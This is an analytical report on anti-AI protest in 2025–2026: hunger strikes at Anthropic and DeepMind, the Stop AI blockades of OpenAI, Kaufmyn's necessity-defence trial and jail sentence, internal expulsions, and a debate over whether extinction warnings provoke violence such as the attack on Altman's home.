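Trazzi's documentary, which he offered as his follow-up to Samin, reached a fairly large audience but did not hold it for long. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, an update to donors, he reports 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is just under two minutes per view, so most people who clicked on it cannot have heard much of the argument. The video cost about $13,500 in contractors' fees.

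There is slightly more evidence of influence at DeepMind than at Anthropic. During the London fast, Trazzi reported talking with two sympathetic employees and with David Silver, a prominent researcher there, who was vaguely sympathetic. Samin doubted that this meant much, saying that some people at DeepMind already thought extinction was very likely and still worked there. But he thought the strike might give them a reason to raise the subject with colleagues.

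At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, about two weeks after the documentary came out, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if every other big AI company was willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange from a newsletter by Robert Wright. Trazzi calls this the main impact of his video. Friends at DeepMind had sent him comments about the video, so he assumes that people watched it inside the company and that this put pressure on Hassabis, or led to Chang's question.

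The strike may have influenced Hassabis's answer, but the evidence is thin. He went on to say that he was already on record as wanting companies to collaborate scientifically as AGI came closer, so he might have given the same answer without the strike. He did not mention the strike in the part of his reply that Wright quoted. He also said only that he thought he would advocate a pause, and did not promise that DeepMind would halt. Even so, his answer was close to what Trazzi had asked for. Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop by itself got no such answer. Neither protest appears to have led to any law or government policy.

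Others have continued to use the tactic. In late November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters over recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each new version is better at making further improvements. He published eight conditions and said he would leave if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One was that Anthropic halt all AI research and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Another was that it put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The company had already given investors a similar warning in the prospectus for its stock market flotation.

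Samin complained in 2025 that it was unclear when the strikers would stop. Callender has been much clearer, saying he will end his fast if his health falls below limits he set himself or if he decides his time would be better spent on something else. Callender was on his tenth day on 2 December, when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their willingness to take drastic measures.

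## What came of the OpenAI blockades, in court and inside Stop AI?

Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's offices led to one known conviction, that of Wynd Kaufmyn, who got a week in jail. They did not visibly delay OpenAI's work. Reichstadter faced charges too, but there seems to be no public record of how his case ended. By the time a jury heard Kaufmyn's case in 2026, he had apparently left Stop AI, and his co-founder Sam Kirchner had disappeared.

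### The blockades

Members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times between October 2024 and February 2025. In 2024, three of them chained themselves to the doors to try to stop employees from going to work, according to Levy's report for the local radio station KALW, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*.

The best documented blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. The group was already facing charges over the 2024 protests. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would lock the doors, and invited anyone who agreed to join. Reichstadter said they had a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. He then put a steel chain through the handles of the front doors, locked it, and sat down in front with Kaufmyn and others.

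OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's press release *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police detained several of them, including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, and cut the chain.

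KQED reported that the offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade can hardly have slowed OpenAI's work. Sixteen days later, San Francisco mayor Daniel Lurie spoke at the opening of the company's new headquarters in the same district. But the protesters also wanted to make their case in court, and the blockade gave them the chance.

### The subpoena and the December arrest

Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours. The three readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business, and told KQED they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI advertised the trial as the first time in history that "a jury of normal people" would hear about the extinction threat from AI.

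The blockades got much of their publicity before the trial. In November 2025, a member of the defence team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and the story made national news. Reichstadter said the blockades were the reason Altman had been called to account for "consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

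Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria E. Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and in December the court quashed it, according to Gazetteer SF. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it, but there is no sign that Altman testified.

The trial was due to start on Friday 5 December. On Wednesday 3 December, Reichstadter announced on X that he would protest at OpenAI again, although a judge had ordered him to stay off the premises after an earlier arrest. Police arrested him there on Thursday for allegedly violating the order, and he was still in San Francisco County Jail without bond the next day. He had always said he was willing to go to jail. The court postponed the trial to 29 January, and it was later delayed again.

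### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn went on trial in San Francisco Superior Court in the late spring of 2026, the first member of Stop AI to do so in the city. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, the greater-harm defence that Stop AI had counted on from the start. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant has to show that all of these are more likely true than not:

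- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- she did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid;
- she believed that what she did was necessary to prevent the harm;
- a reasonable person would have believed so too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

A judge can keep the defence from the jury if there is too little evidence for any one of these, and American judges have usually done so when protesters have raised it.

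Kaufmyn could easily meet some of the conditions. Nobody seems to doubt her sincerity, she had no part in building the technology, and padlocking a door does little harm compared with human extinction. An emergency is harder to show, because although Reichstadter called the threat "imminent" before he locked the doors, he has also said that no one knows how close it is, and Kaufmyn's own estimate was one to three years. She also had legal alternatives, since Pause AI lobbies and marches without breaking the law. Activists can answer that lawful methods have not stopped the race, but courts generally ask whether a lawful option was available, not whether it was working.

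The biggest difficulty is showing that the act would help prevent the harm. A jury could accept everything Stop AI believes about AGI and still not see how chaining the doors of a closed office would do that.

No report of the trial seems to state whether Judge Michael Begert allowed the defence, but there is some reason to think he did. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Russell has accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", a view much more relevant to whether Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable than to whether she was trespassing. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), also wrote that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking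 the law.

Neither point shows whether the jurors rejected the necessity defence or never had the chance to consider it. A judge can hear an expert and still decline to instruct the jury on necessity, and ynet, writing two months after the verdict, relied on American and British reports.

### Kaufmyn's conviction and sentence

The San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced the conviction on 9 June 2026. The jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last offence also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after the police tell them to leave; there was no riot in the ordinary sense. Mishaan said Begert then dismissed the first charge "because of first amendment issues". Begert's reason may have been that California's law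 against interfering with a business exempts constitutionally protected activity.

Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is a strong description of sitting outside a closed office, although a chained exit could endanger anyone inside. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony and made her "disappointed in humans".

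She faced up to a year in jail and had guessed before the trial that she would get about 30 days. The court sentenced her to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven because each day in jail counted as two. It also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which Mishaan planned to challenge, and to pay fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She began her jail term on 14 August.

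IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) and Democracy Now! reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. That can only be true if it means jailed after a conviction, because Reichstadter had spent at least one night in jail the previous December.

The jail term drew more publicity than the trial, with coverage on news sites as far away as Britain and Israel. But only about 20 people turned up when the group announced her sentence, roughly as many as before the trial, so the case does not seem to have attracted many new supporters.

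The trial also didn't give Stop AI a legal way to keep blocking doors, as the group had originally hoped. Even an acquittal wouldn't have, because one jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts. Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that the group was turning its attention from AI executives to the legislators in City Hall, since "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who once came to her divorce party. The board can't ban superintelligence worldwide, but it can pass a resolution, and asking for one is much closer to what Pause AI does than to a blockade.

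### What happened to Reichstadter's case?

There appears to be no public record of a trial, plea, dismissal or sentence for Reichstadter over the OpenAI blockades, or of the outcome of his December arrest. Morgan wrote in February 2026 that he was still awaiting trial. The District Attorney's announcement in June names only Kaufmyn, and no one seems to have explained why the court tried her without him. It is unclear how long he stayed in jail in December, but he was free by 1 May 2026, when he climbed the bridge in Washington again.

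Reichstadter returned to San Francisco for the opening of Kaufmyn's trial. Outside City Hall he repeated his call for an immediate ban, at times close to tears. This seems to be his last well-documented public appearance. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at the company's headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) describes the protesters as AI researchers and community members. It is not clear whether Reichstadter was among them.

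### Did he leave Stop AI, or did it remove him?

Morgan writes in her profile of Reichstadter that he left Stop AI in August 2025 "amid internal disputes". If so, he left before he began his fast outside Anthropic. But on 14 April 2026 Stop AI posted on X that it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner in 2025, as Goldman reported.

Journalists continued to describe Reichstadter as part of Stop AI. In November 2025, Levy counted him as a member and listed the 30-day hunger strike among the group's actions. KQED called him a member that December. Gazetteer SF called him "currently affiliated" when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, after Stop AI's post.

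These accounts are mostly easy to reconcile. Reichstadter was Kaufmyn's co-defendant and appeared beside her at hearings and press conferences, so a reporter could assume he was a member. Morgan also says he kept ties to the group while acting independently and recruiting people to the cause. He probably stopped being a formal member in about August 2025 but kept working with his former colleagues.

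It is hard to tell whether Reichstadter quit or was forced out, since people often describe the same departure both ways. Stop AI published its account four days after an attack on Altman's home, when it had an obvious reason to distance itself from its more controversial founders, but the account may still be true. Nobody has said publicly what the disputes were about.

### Kirchner's expulsion

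Kirchner's departure about three months later was a separate matter. Matthew Hall, whom Stop AI had elected leader that autumn, alleges that in November 2025 Kirchner asked him for access to the group's money and hit him several times in the head when Hall refused. According to Hall, Kirchner also said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Morgan reports that Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him.

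On 21 November he missed a court hearing over the blockades, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day. Goldman reported that callers had told police he was threatening to go there and "murder people". Members of Stop AI told Morgan they knew of no specific threats, but the group said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon. There is no report that he attacked anyone at an AI company. When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he vanished, and during her livestreamed press conference she asked him to get in touch.

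Stop AI was already changing its message by then. Hall thought people who become too scared "just kind of shut down", and Kaufmyn said the group now also talked about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs because it didn't want the message to be "all doom". Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion began mentoring Stop AI on how activists can look after one another. At its last public event of 2025, a vigil outside City Hall, Stop AI prayed for everyone's safety, including that of AI company employees.

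### Do warnings of extinction lead to violence?

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. According to the criminal complaint, officers found him carrying a document about "our impending extinction" (Fortune, 2026).

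Pause AI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used both groups' online forums. Pause AI counted 34 messages from him over two years and said that none explicitly called for violence. One from December 2025 read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting.

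Nirit Weiss-Blatt had already warned that talk of doom can push anxious people towards violence, and she told Goldman that such attacks should surprise no one. She saw the lockdown over Kirchner as an earlier sign. In her Techdirt essay, she had quoted him as saying that OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". By her account, he used this claim to justify almost anything he might do.

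Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was too simplistic to lump these groups together. He distinguished people who want to destroy technology by force from people who want to regulate or pause it, and said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He thought ignoring people's concerns can make some of them more extreme, and gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

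Holly Elmore of Pause AI US said the attack had led people to smear her group, which has always prohibited violence. She pointed out that Moreno-Gama had used a public, global forum and had never had an official role. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

Weiss-Blatt is probably right that frightening people can contribute to violence. If the complaint describes the document accurately, fear of extinction was at least on the suspect's mind. Lubrano's reply doesn't really answer this point, since a peaceful group can still spread a message that a few people respond to with violence. Sizemore's reply is sensible but untested. Moreno-Gama had found two groups that offered him something nonviolent to do, and if the allegations are true, that did not keep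 him from turning to violence.

But we can't infer much from two cases about how often this happens among the many people who have heard that AI might kill everyone. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) placed the attack within a much broader public backlash against AI, so activists who talk about extinction are not the only source of anger. And if the danger is real, people need to hear about it, just as they need to hear about a pandemic even though some will panic.

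Activists can still choose how to word their warning. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, who advises Stop AI and thinks AGI would eventually be lethal, publicly asked people to stop saying that AGI "may kill us all by 2027". This seems better than either silence or carrying on as before, because activists would give up only a precise date that they can't support anyway.

Reichstadter made a remark about bullets in 2024, but his recorded protests were all nonviolent, and so were his appeals to others to act. Outside the courthouse in November 2025, he said he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" to protect his children's future. He believes in the danger of AI about as strongly as anybody does, and that belief led him to protest with a padlock and a fast, and to spend some time in jail.
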